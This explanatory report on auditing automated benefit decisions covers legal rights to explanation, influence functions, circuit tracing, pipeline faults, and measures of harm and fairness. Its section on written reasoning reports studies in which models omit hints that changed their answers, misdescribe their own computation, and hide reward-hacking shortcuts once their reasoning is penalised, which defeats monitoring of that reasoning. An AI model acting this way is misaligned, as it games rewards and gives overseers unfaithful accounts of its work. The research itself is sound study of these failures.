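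The court ruled that trade secrets do not automatically block the right. An organisation that considers some of the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The formula that would be useless in a letter can therefore reach an official who can have it tested. Austria's rule, which generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk, conflicts with the GDPR. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, notes that the dispute went back to the Austrian court.

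The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can apply even when someone else takes the final step. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that under an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, calculating a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. By analogy, the right could cover a benefits office whose staff nearly always stop payments when a file is flagged, but might not cover one whose staff examine each file afresh.

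The EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation when a person makes a decision with an AI system's help. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation using the system. The right covers the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence where it covers the case.

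According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed postponement, officials explained that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk.

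Applicants to a public office may have to wait even longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules start only once their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office began using its model in 2026 and did not change the design, its applicants might not be able to rely on Article 86 until that 2030 deadline.

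## Can a decision be traced to training data, internal computation or a faulty stage?

A letter that gives two missing documents as the reason for a flag does not explain why the model counts missing documents against applicants. The model's weights come from past records, so an auditor can look for the records that caused this. If the model is a neural network, the auditor can also try to trace the computation from input to output. If the decision was wrong, someone must then work out which stage to repair.

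### Leaving out one past case

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The most direct method, called leave-one-out, is to delete one example, retrain the model, and compare the outputs.

Suppose the benefits office used a simpler model that scores a new application by the share of similar past applications that investigators labelled erroneous. If nine past applications are similar and investigators labelled five of them erroneous, the score is 5/9, or about 0.56. If the auditor removes one of those five, the score falls to 4/8, or 0.50. If the auditor instead removes one of the other four, the score rises to 5/8, or about 0.63.

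The office flags scores of 0.5 and above, so it would still flag the application after losing any one of the five records. Removing two of the five gives 3/7, or 0.43, and the flag disappears. It also disappears if the auditor keeps all nine records and corrects one wrong label, which gives 4/9, or 0.44. The result therefore depends on how many records the auditor changes at once, and on whether the auditor deletes or corrects them. An auditor who only deleted records one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of the five mattered to the decision.

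Leave-one-out also needs a new training run for every example. That is feasible for a small formula fitted to a few thousand records, but not for a model that takes weeks to train.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate such effects for small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting an example, they calculate how the trained model would change if that example counted very slightly more. The influence of a training example z on a test case is

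I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits a case, and ∇ is its slope with respect to the weights. Reading from the right:

- **∇L(z)** is the push that the training example exerts on the weights. Examples that the model fits badly push harder, so outliers and mislabelled records tend to have more influence.
- **H⁻¹** converts the push into a movement. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss on all the training data curves around the current weights. Where it curves steeply, the other examples resist the push and the weights hardly move.
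- **∇L(z_test)** measures how much that movement affects the case under audit.

Deleting one of n examples removes 1/n of the total weight, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n. Every term in the formula comes from the existing model, so the auditor doesn't have to retrain it. The auditor computes H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once, then needs only one multiplication per training example. For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, but Koh and Liang approximate the product without writing H out.

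The nine applications are few enough to check the formula by hand. The model can be treated as having one weight θ, with the logistic function of θ equal to 5/9. For an erroneous case, the slope of the loss is −4/9, and H is 5/9 × 4/9 ≈ 0.247. Removing the case moves θ by (1/9) × (−4/9) / 0.247 = −0.2, which lowers the score by about 0.247 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05, to 0.506. The exact score is 0.50, and the estimate differs slightly because the formula approximates a curved change with a straight line.

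Auditors also need to check the sign of an influence score. In Koh and Liang's formula, a negative value means the training example helps the model fit the test case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite convention, in which removing an example with a positive score should make the model less confident.

Koh and Liang showed how the method could find a fault in hospital records. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Reading the weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger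 weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers calculated influences for one misclassified child, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

All four of those records were correct. The problem was that the data included too few children, and deleting the influential records would have left none. An auditor can therefore use influence to choose which records to examine, but still has to judge whether a record's label is wrong, whether similar cases are missing, or whether the model has learned something true.

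In another experiment, Koh and Liang reversed the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 emails, each labelled as spam or not spam. A person could repair the data with fewer checks by going through the emails in order of influence than by checking them at random or starting with those the model fitted worst. The benefits office could order its old files the same way to decide which ones a second investigator should read first.

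### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The formula assumes that the error surface is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. It should therefore work well for the office's logistic regression once training is complete, but neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a network with 2,616 weights that classified handwritten digits and had not finished converging.

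The result did not carry over to larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, also used handwritten digits and compared the estimates with retraining for the 40 most influential examples. For the test digit that each network got most wrong, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.95 in a small network but 0.24 in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. In a tiny network that classified irises, removing the training penalty on large weights reduced the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings from 0.97 to 0.51. The correlation also varied widely between test cases, so an auditor who got a sensible answer for one case could not assume that the next would be equally good.

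For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test pictures the researchers tried. The method of checking the estimates may partly explain this, because removing one photograph in a million hardly changes a model, while training for two more passes through the data considerably changed the loss on one of the test pictures. Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of examples instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) likewise re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates, because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

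Part of the answer is that the formula estimates something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining. When H has no usable inverse, as often happens in neural networks, programmers add a small correction to it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that such corrections move the estimate away from that result and closer to what would happen if someone adjusted the trained model to fit one example less well while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. The estimate can still help an auditor find suspicious records, but it does not support a statement such as "without this record, the office would not have flagged you".

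### From influence functions to language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, approximating H separately for each layer. The most influential passages often just shared words with the output in smaller models, but were more likely to share a theme with it in larger ones. A passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases were in reverse order. The researchers could not retrain models of that size to check whether the highest-ranked passages had really caused the outputs.

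In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made that check on smaller language models. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They selected the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The deleted sentences must have mattered for these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

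The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For sentences with words like "himself", the share was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found such sentences every time. For facts, the highest share was 35%. Many of the other examples were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, most of the top ten named only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France.

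Facts were also hard to remove. Deleting the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so for most facts that the full model got right, none of the deleted sentences was essential. Some answers improved; for example, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital once "Warsaw" was removed as a competitor. The largest of these models was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models use, and each version was trained only once. The percentages may therefore not apply to the model that a benefits office would buy.

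Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, try to estimate the effect of training data more accurately by calculating how a small change in a training example's weight would pass through every step of the training run, instead of approximating from the final model. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this approach promising but note that it is hard to use for many queries at once. It would therefore suit an audit of one disputed decision better than a review of 10,000 decisions.

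Standard methods measure training data's influence on the whole output, so the results may reflect its topic or sentence structure. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a chosen behaviour, such as a tendency to treat people who move often as dishonest. Averaging scores across a long document can also hide the influence of one important sentence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) scores each token separately and ranks documents by their highest-scoring tokens.

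Even a good ranking of training examples by influence may not show how to change the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that in language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. It therefore compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight and rewriting them. The nine applications showed that these changes have different results.

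### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its trillions of tokens of training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It then retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents by relevance, but doesn't estimate their influence on the output. An index of the training data makes the search fast. The tool needs the complete training data, which few developers publish.

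A match shows that the text was in the model's training data, but not that the model would have written something else without that document. Suppose a language model summarises an applicant's letter and adds the phrase "a history of undeclared income", which the letter does not contain. OLMoTrace might find the phrase in hundreds of published tribunal decisions. This would give the auditor a useful clue, that the phrase is stock legal language, but the auditor would not learn whether any one decision caused the error.

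The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because small changes to the text can prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than another method, because each new name interrupted the match and left only short fragments that appeared in many files.

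### Following the computation inside a model

None of these methods shows what a model did with a particular input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way to draw the model's computation for one input as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the words of the input, internal features and possible outputs, and its arrows show how strongly each node affected the next.

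A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between words, and a second network then transforms the information at each position. This network's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to produce nearly the same results using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6".

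To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The features then affect one another linearly, so software can calculate the size of each direct effect. An "error node" stands for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. Finally, the researchers remove the weak connections to make the graph readable.

The graph describes the replacement model, so a path in it is only a hypothesis about the original model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), shows how to test such a hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it first identified Texas. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted the California features. The answer changed to Sacramento, as it should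 if the model used the state as an intermediate step.

The free program *circuit-tracer* lets users run the same kind of test by setting a feature to any value and observing the output. An auditor could use it on a language model that recommends which benefit applications to investigate. If a graph linked a recommendation to a feature for foreign names, the auditor could switch that feature off. If the recommendation stayed the same, the path shown in the graph would be wrong or incomplete.

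Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only part of the mechanism. According to the reading notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model matched the original model's next token on only half of the prompts. Error nodes make up the difference for any one prompt, but when they are large, much of the computation remains unexplained. The decision an applicant appeals may therefore be one that cannot be traced.

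Later work has addressed some of the limits. The original graphs could show that a model used a particular earlier word but not why it attended to that word, and researchers at Anthropic extended the method to attention in July 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that lets outsiders trace models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) combines tracing to training data with tracing to internal computation. It uses influence functions to find the training examples that contributed to particular internal components, then changes the training data to see whether those components develop differently.

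### Is a model's written reasoning an explanation?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and it can reveal misconduct that is hard to detect in the answer. But it is also generated text, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead produced an explanation of the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

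Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model by adding something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added a remark to questions suggesting that the user favoured a wrong answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the remark and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

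Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the idea with models trained to reason at length. They asked the same question with and without a hint, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the test design still works. A changed answer shows that the hint had an effect, so an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete.

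Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers often penalise models for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning as well during one training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

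Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that this was a small run that did not produce any model on sale. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is the best evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

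The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.) The post warns that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected reasoning. An auditor who wants to rely on written reasoning should therefore ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised its content, including in earlier models.

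The auditor can then treat the reasoning as a list of suspected causes and test them one by one. If a language model recommends an investigation and its reasoning cites inconsistent dates in the applicant's letter, the auditor can correct the dates and run the model again. If the recommendation remains, the dates were not necessary for it. The auditor should also change details that the reasoning leaves out, such as the applicant's name.

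### Which stage was at fault?

An auditor needs to reconstruct a decision before assigning a fault to a stage. The log should contain the input exactly as the software received it, the time, the version of the model, the threshold, the output and anything staff did next. A separate version record should identify the data, labels, code, settings and random starting values behind each model. If the software flags a file because documents are missing and they arrive a day later, the archived file will be complete, and without the log the benefits office might be unable to explain the flag.

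With good records, the auditor can narrow the search in stages, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Run the logged version of the model on the logged input. If the result differs from the logged output, the office was using different software or its records are wrong.
2. Compare the logged input with the original letters. A mismatch points to the collection of data or to the code that counts documents.
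3. Run the previous version of the model on the same input. If it gives a different result, look at what changed between the versions.
4. Change one stage, hold the others fixed, and run the whole process again, including the training if necessary.

Researchers can look for the source of unfairness in a machine learning pipeline, the sequence of steps from raw data to decision, by removing a step and comparing the results. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) compared each of 37 pipelines with a version that lacked a particular data preparation step. Some steps that looked purely technical made the predictions less fair to one group. An auditor who compared only the finished models would have seen the unfairness but might have blamed the learning method.

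Holding everything else fixed is difficult. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, each pair of models began with the same weights but received the training text in a different order, so some of the difference between them could have come from the order. An auditor can estimate this noise by repeating the unchanged process several times. Suppose a neural network is trained ten times and its false positive rate for tenants ranges from 8% to 10%. If a single run with corrected labels gives 9.5%, the correction has no visible effect, whereas a rate of 4% would be hard to explain by chance.

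For a large language model, a full rerun may cost more than the whole audit. The auditor can still change and rerun the later stages, such as the office's instructions to the model or the rule that turns its answer into a flag. If no change to these stages removes the fault, it is probably in the purchased model, and the supplier has to continue the search.

### When several stages share a fault

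Even perfect reruns may not identify one faulty stage. Suppose again that both documents missing from the file of the applicant who scored 0.2 were waiting for a scan. Counting them on arrival would remove the flag. Training the model on confirmed overpayments instead of ticked boxes would also remove it, if this reduced the weight of a missing document from 1.2 to 0.5 and left the other weights unchanged, because the score would fall to −1.2. So would raising the threshold to 0.6. Since changing any one of these stages would have prevented the flag, testing whether a change prevents it does not show which stage was at fault.

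The opposite can also happen. Another applicant has moved three times and has one document missing, but the software counts three as missing because two others are waiting to be scanned. The table shows the score after each repair.

| | Trained on ticked boxes | Trained on confirmed overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| Three documents counted as missing | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| One document counted as missing | 0.6 | −0.1 |

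Repairing either stage alone leaves the score above zero, and the office still flags the file. An auditor who tried one repair at a time could conclude that neither stage was at fault, even though repairing both removes the flag.

The table also doesn't show how much each fault contributed. Correcting the count lowers the score by 2.4 if it is done first, but by only 1.0 if the label has already been changed, because each wrongly counted document then matters less. Shapley values would average the two orders and assign 1.7 to the count and 1.4 to the label. These add up to the total of 3.1, but they come from a rule for sharing credit, and the four scores are more useful for deciding which fault to repair first.

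If the same scanning delay affected the old records, the office could correct the software by using the new count with the existing weights, or by recounting the documents in every old file and retraining the model. Both reruns change only the implementation, but they can give different scores. The auditor has to state which one the office ran, and an applicant's appeal may depend on the choice.

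## How are the type, severity and prevalence of effects measured?

Repairing a faulty stage protects future applicants, but the auditor still needs an impact audit to find out how the wrong flags have already affected people.

Suppose an auditor follows up all 10,000 of the benefits office's applications at the end of the year. Of these, 9,700 contained no errors, but the office flagged 873 of those. Of the 873 people affected, 600 waited less than two weeks for their money, 229 waited longer, and 44 fell behind on their rent.

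### Which effects belong on the list?

Before counting anything, the auditor needs a list of effects to look for. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mainly from computing research, and sorted the harms they describe into five types with 20 subtypes. The examples in the table come from the invented benefits office.

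| Type of harm | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | Staff come to regard people who move often as dishonest |
| Allocative | The system withholds money, information or opportunities from disadvantaged groups | A payment stops during an investigation |
| Quality of service | The system works worse for some groups | The scanner misreads foreign documents, so the applicants have to send them again |
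| Interpersonal | The system damages relations between people or with institutions, including their privacy, health or sense of control | An applicant cannot sleep after receiving the letter |
| Societal | The system harms institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | A whole neighbourhood stops trusting the office |

One flag can cause several of these harms. An applicant whose payment stops may also be unable to sleep, and an auditor who recorded only one type of harm per person would miss one of the two.

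The list should also cover more than the system's errors. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Some speakers also described changing the way they talk so that the software would understand them, and an audit that measured only error rates would miss that extra work.

An auditor won't count an effect that is missing from the list, however common it is. If the auditor's form has boxes for a short wait, a long wait and unpaid rent, it can't record that someone withdrew a valid application because the letter was frightening. People who heard about the investigations and never applied are not among the 10,000 at all. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy, including theirs, can divert attention from other harms. They searched mostly academic work with a largely Western outlook and left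 out much of what affected communities have written. An auditor can reduce the problem by reading complaints and interviewing applicants before settling the list, and by leaving space on the form for other effects.

Companies also add to the list of effects they test for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company's standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance. Until then, a model could have encouraged unhealthy attachment without affecting its results on these tests.

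### How severe was each effect?

Severity depends on how much a person loses, how long the loss lasts, whether anyone can undo it, and how well that person can bear it. If two applicants receive the same payment ten days late, one who has savings may hardly notice, while one who has to borrow at high interest may still be repaying the loan months after the office has paid. An eviction would be even harder to reverse than that debt.

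The simplest scale for the benefits office would have three levels:

| Level | What happened | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment was less than two weeks late | 600 |
| 2 | The payment was later than that, but the applicant kept up with the rent | 229 |
| 3 | The applicant fell behind on rent | 44 |

This scale covers duration and one serious consequence, but it puts the applicant with the expensive loan at the lowest level. The auditor can avoid this by separately recording the size of the loss, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and the person's circumstances before assigning a level.

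Severity also has to be judged separately from frequency. On the Eticas scale, the severity of a privacy leak depends on its rate, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues add an exception for regulated settings, where a single leak may deserve a higher severity regardless of the rate. The exception is needed because one leaked address can endanger someone, such as a person hiding from a violent partner.

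Numbers on a severity scale usually show only the order of the levels. Level 3 is worse than level 1, but not necessarily three times as bad. Adding these numbers, or multiplying them as engineers do in failure modes and effects analysis, treats them as if they measured how much worse one level is than another. The next table multiplies the number of people at each level by three different sets of scores that all rank the levels in the same order.

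| Scores for levels 1, 2 and 3 | Short waits | Long waits | Unpaid rent | Share of the total from unpaid rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 600 | 458 | 132 | 11% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 600 | 687 | 440 | 25% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 600 | 2,290 | 4,400 | 60% |

The choice of scores can decide what the office does next. Suppose it can afford either faster checks, which would spare 300 people a short wait, or emergency payments, which would spare the 44 people in arrears any harm. With the first set of scores, faster checks prevent more harm, by 300 points to 132. With the last set, emergency payments prevent more, by 4,400 points to 300. The auditor should therefore publish the number of people at each level. If managers insist on a single total, someone has to decide openly how many short waits are as bad as one case of unpaid rent, preferably after asking people who have experienced both.

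### Do different raters give the same answer?

Dates can settle how long a payment took, but someone has to judge how badly a delay hurt. As with the labels in the old records, the auditor can have two people judge the same cases independently. The share of cases on which they agree is easy to understand but can flatter them, because two people who answered at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

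κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a paper on AI agents that interrupt their users with requests, two people sorted the same 100 cases into three classes. They agreed on 90% of the cases, and kappa was 0.84.

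When severe cases are rare, raters can have high overall agreement without agreeing on a single severe case. Suppose two caseworkers rate 100 wrongly flagged applicants, and each finds five severe cases, but they pick different people. They agree on 90 of the 100, as the raters in *Ask Less, Ask Better* did, but all 90 are people neither caseworker rated as severely harmed. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

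Agreement between raters also depends on which cases they rate. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to rate the severity of 50 harassing comments, and 604 people later rated the six used in the experiments. The intraclass correlation between the people's ratings and the model's was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the six were chosen because the model rated three as mild and three as severe, and none were moderate. It is easier to agree about a mild insult and a severe threat than about two moderate comments, so the result is little evidence of agreement on borderline cases.

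It makes sense to include former applicants among the raters, because two comfortably paid caseworkers may agree and still underestimate how seriously ten days without money affects a family with no savings.

### A share of whom?

Prevalence is the share of a group that is affected, so it depends on which group is counted. The 44 people who fell behind on rent are 5% of the 873 wrongly flagged applicants, which is the risk to someone the office wrongly flags. They are also 0.44% of all 10,000 applicants, which is the risk to anyone who applies. Both figures are accurate, but an office that wants to look careful will prefer the lower one and a campaigner will prefer the higher one. A report should therefore give the number of people affected and name the group used for each percentage.

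The auditor in the example followed up every application, which few offices can afford. A random sample costs less but can miss rare effects. A sample of 500 applicants would contain about two of the people with unpaid rent and would have an 11% chance of containing none. A sample of 200 drawn from the 873 people who were wrongly flagged would contain about ten with unpaid rent.

### How many people must the auditor check?

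The office wants to know whether it wrongly flags applicants in one of two groups, M and N, more often than in the other. Among applicants without errors, it flagged 291 of 1,940 in group M and 582 of 7,760 in group N, so the false positive rates are 15% and 7.5%.

An auditor who had to rely on a sample would first decide how large a risk of error to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of announcing a gap when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power). For two rates a and b, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

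n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 15% and 7.5%, the formula gives about 275 applications per group, and a slightly stricter version gives about 280. Since 3% of applications contain errors, the auditor would have to check about 290 per group to get 280 without errors.

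A sample of this size can show that a gap exists but not measure it precisely. If the office had flagged 42 of the 280 people from group M and 21 of the 280 from group N, the estimated gap would be 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 13. The auditor would need far more people to detect a smaller gap. Detecting a difference between 15% and 12% would take about 2,000 people from each group, and group M has only 1,940 error-free applicants in a year. When an audit of a small office finds "no significant difference", the sample may have been too small to detect one.

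The auditor should sample the groups separately, because only a fifth of the applicants belong to group M and a simple random sample of 560 would include about 112 of them. But equal samples don't reflect the groups' shares of the population. Averaging the two samples would give an overall false positive rate of 11.25%, whereas the true rate, with group N counting four times as much, is 9%. *Ask Less, Ask Better* similarly cautions that its raters worked on a sample chosen by class, so their agreement does not give the accuracy over all messages.

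### Why can fairness measures conflict?

The false positive rate covers only people whose applications had no errors. To compare it with other measures, suppose the remaining 300 applications, which did have errors, are spread evenly across the groups, and the model flags 80% of them in each.

| | Group M | Group N |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| With errors | 60 | 240 |
| With errors and flagged | 48 | 192 |
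| Without errors but flagged | 291 | 582 |
| Share of all applications flagged | 17.0% | 9.7% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 7.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 25% |

The impact ratio divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of the most favoured group. New York City requires it in bias audits of hiring software, and under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If the favourable outcome here is getting through without investigation, the ratio is 83.0% / 90.3% = 0.92, which is above that threshold even though people in group M are 1.75 times as likely to be flagged. The auditor therefore has to report which outcome the ratio describes. The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require information about who really made an error.

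Calibration means that, in each group, the model's probabilities match how often applications really contain errors. If the model were well calibrated, at least half of its flags should be correct at the office's threshold of 0.5. Only 240 of the 1,113 flags (22%) are correct. The model is badly calibrated for everyone, and worse for group M. This could happen if developers trained it on the boxes investigators ticked instead of on real errors.

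Retraining could improve the calibration without closing the gap in false positives. Let e be the share of a group's applications that contain errors, s the share of those that the model catches, and v the share of flags that are correct. Then

false positive rate = s × [e / (1 − e)] × [(1 − v) / v]

Suppose that next year 6% of applications from group M and 3% of those from group N contain errors. In both groups, the new model catches 80% of the applications with errors, and a quarter of its flags are correct. The formula gives false positive rates of 15.3% for group M and 7.4% for group N. The office can truthfully report that a flag is now equally likely to be correct in either group, but applicants in group M who made no errors are still about twice as likely as those in group N to face an investigation.

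To bring group M's rate down to 7.4% while catching the same share of errors, the office would need 41% of its flags in that group to be correct, against 25% in group N, so a flag would be stronger evidence of an error in group M. When the groups have different error rates, no useful model can equalise all of these measures unless every flag is correct. In the first year, however, both groups had errors in 3% of applications, so a difference in error rates could not explain the gap.

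The choice of measure depends on whose question the auditor is answering. A caseworker who opens a flagged file needs to know how often flags are correct, while an applicant who has done nothing wrong has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

When there are too many cases for people to read, auditors often use a language model to find the relevant ones. Suppose a model checks the messages of 10,000 applicants and marks 1% of the applicants as mentioning trouble with their rent. The share who actually have trouble with their rent can be far from 1%.

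The correction needs two facts about the detector. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it marks, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unmarked. If p is the true prevalence and q the share marked, the marks consist of real cases found plus false alarms, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

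Solving for p gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80%, small changes in specificity have a large effect:

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence when the detector marks 1% |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.13% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |
| 99% | 0% |

At 99.5%, about 63 of the 10,000 applicants have the problem. The detector finds 50 of them and adds 50 false alarms. At 99%, false alarms alone could account for every mark. If the detector marks fewer cases than the expected number of false alarms, the formula gives a negative number. Researchers usually report this as zero, which does not prove that there were no cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, reported zero whenever its classifier marked less than 3.2%.

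*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect detector tends to overstate rare things and understate common ones. The detector with a specificity of 99.5% switches from overstating to understating at a true prevalence of 2.4%, and most serious harms are rarer than that. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) contains a real case of overcounting. Its classifier sorted conversations in four countries into asking, doing and expressing. In a sample that one of the researchers labelled by hand, it correctly identified 78% of the "expressing" conversations, but only 35% of those it put in that category belonged there, so it counted about 2.2 times as many as there were.

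The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for this. Suppose the auditor tests the detector on 100 applicants known to have rent trouble and 1,000 known to have none. A simplified version of their interval for the estimate of 0.63% runs from almost zero to about 1.2%, and roughly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Testing the detector on more applicants known to have no rent trouble would therefore help much more than reading another 10,000 applicants' messages.

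The choice of cases to check can badly distort the estimate of specificity. An auditor might sensibly have people read the messages of 50 marked and 50 unmarked applicants. About 25 of the marked ones would be false alarms, and nearly all the unmarked ones would be true negatives. The specificity calculated directly from this sample would be 50 / 75, or 67%, when it is really 99.5%. The auditor has to weight the two groups by their true sizes, 100 marked and 9,900 unmarked, before using the formula.

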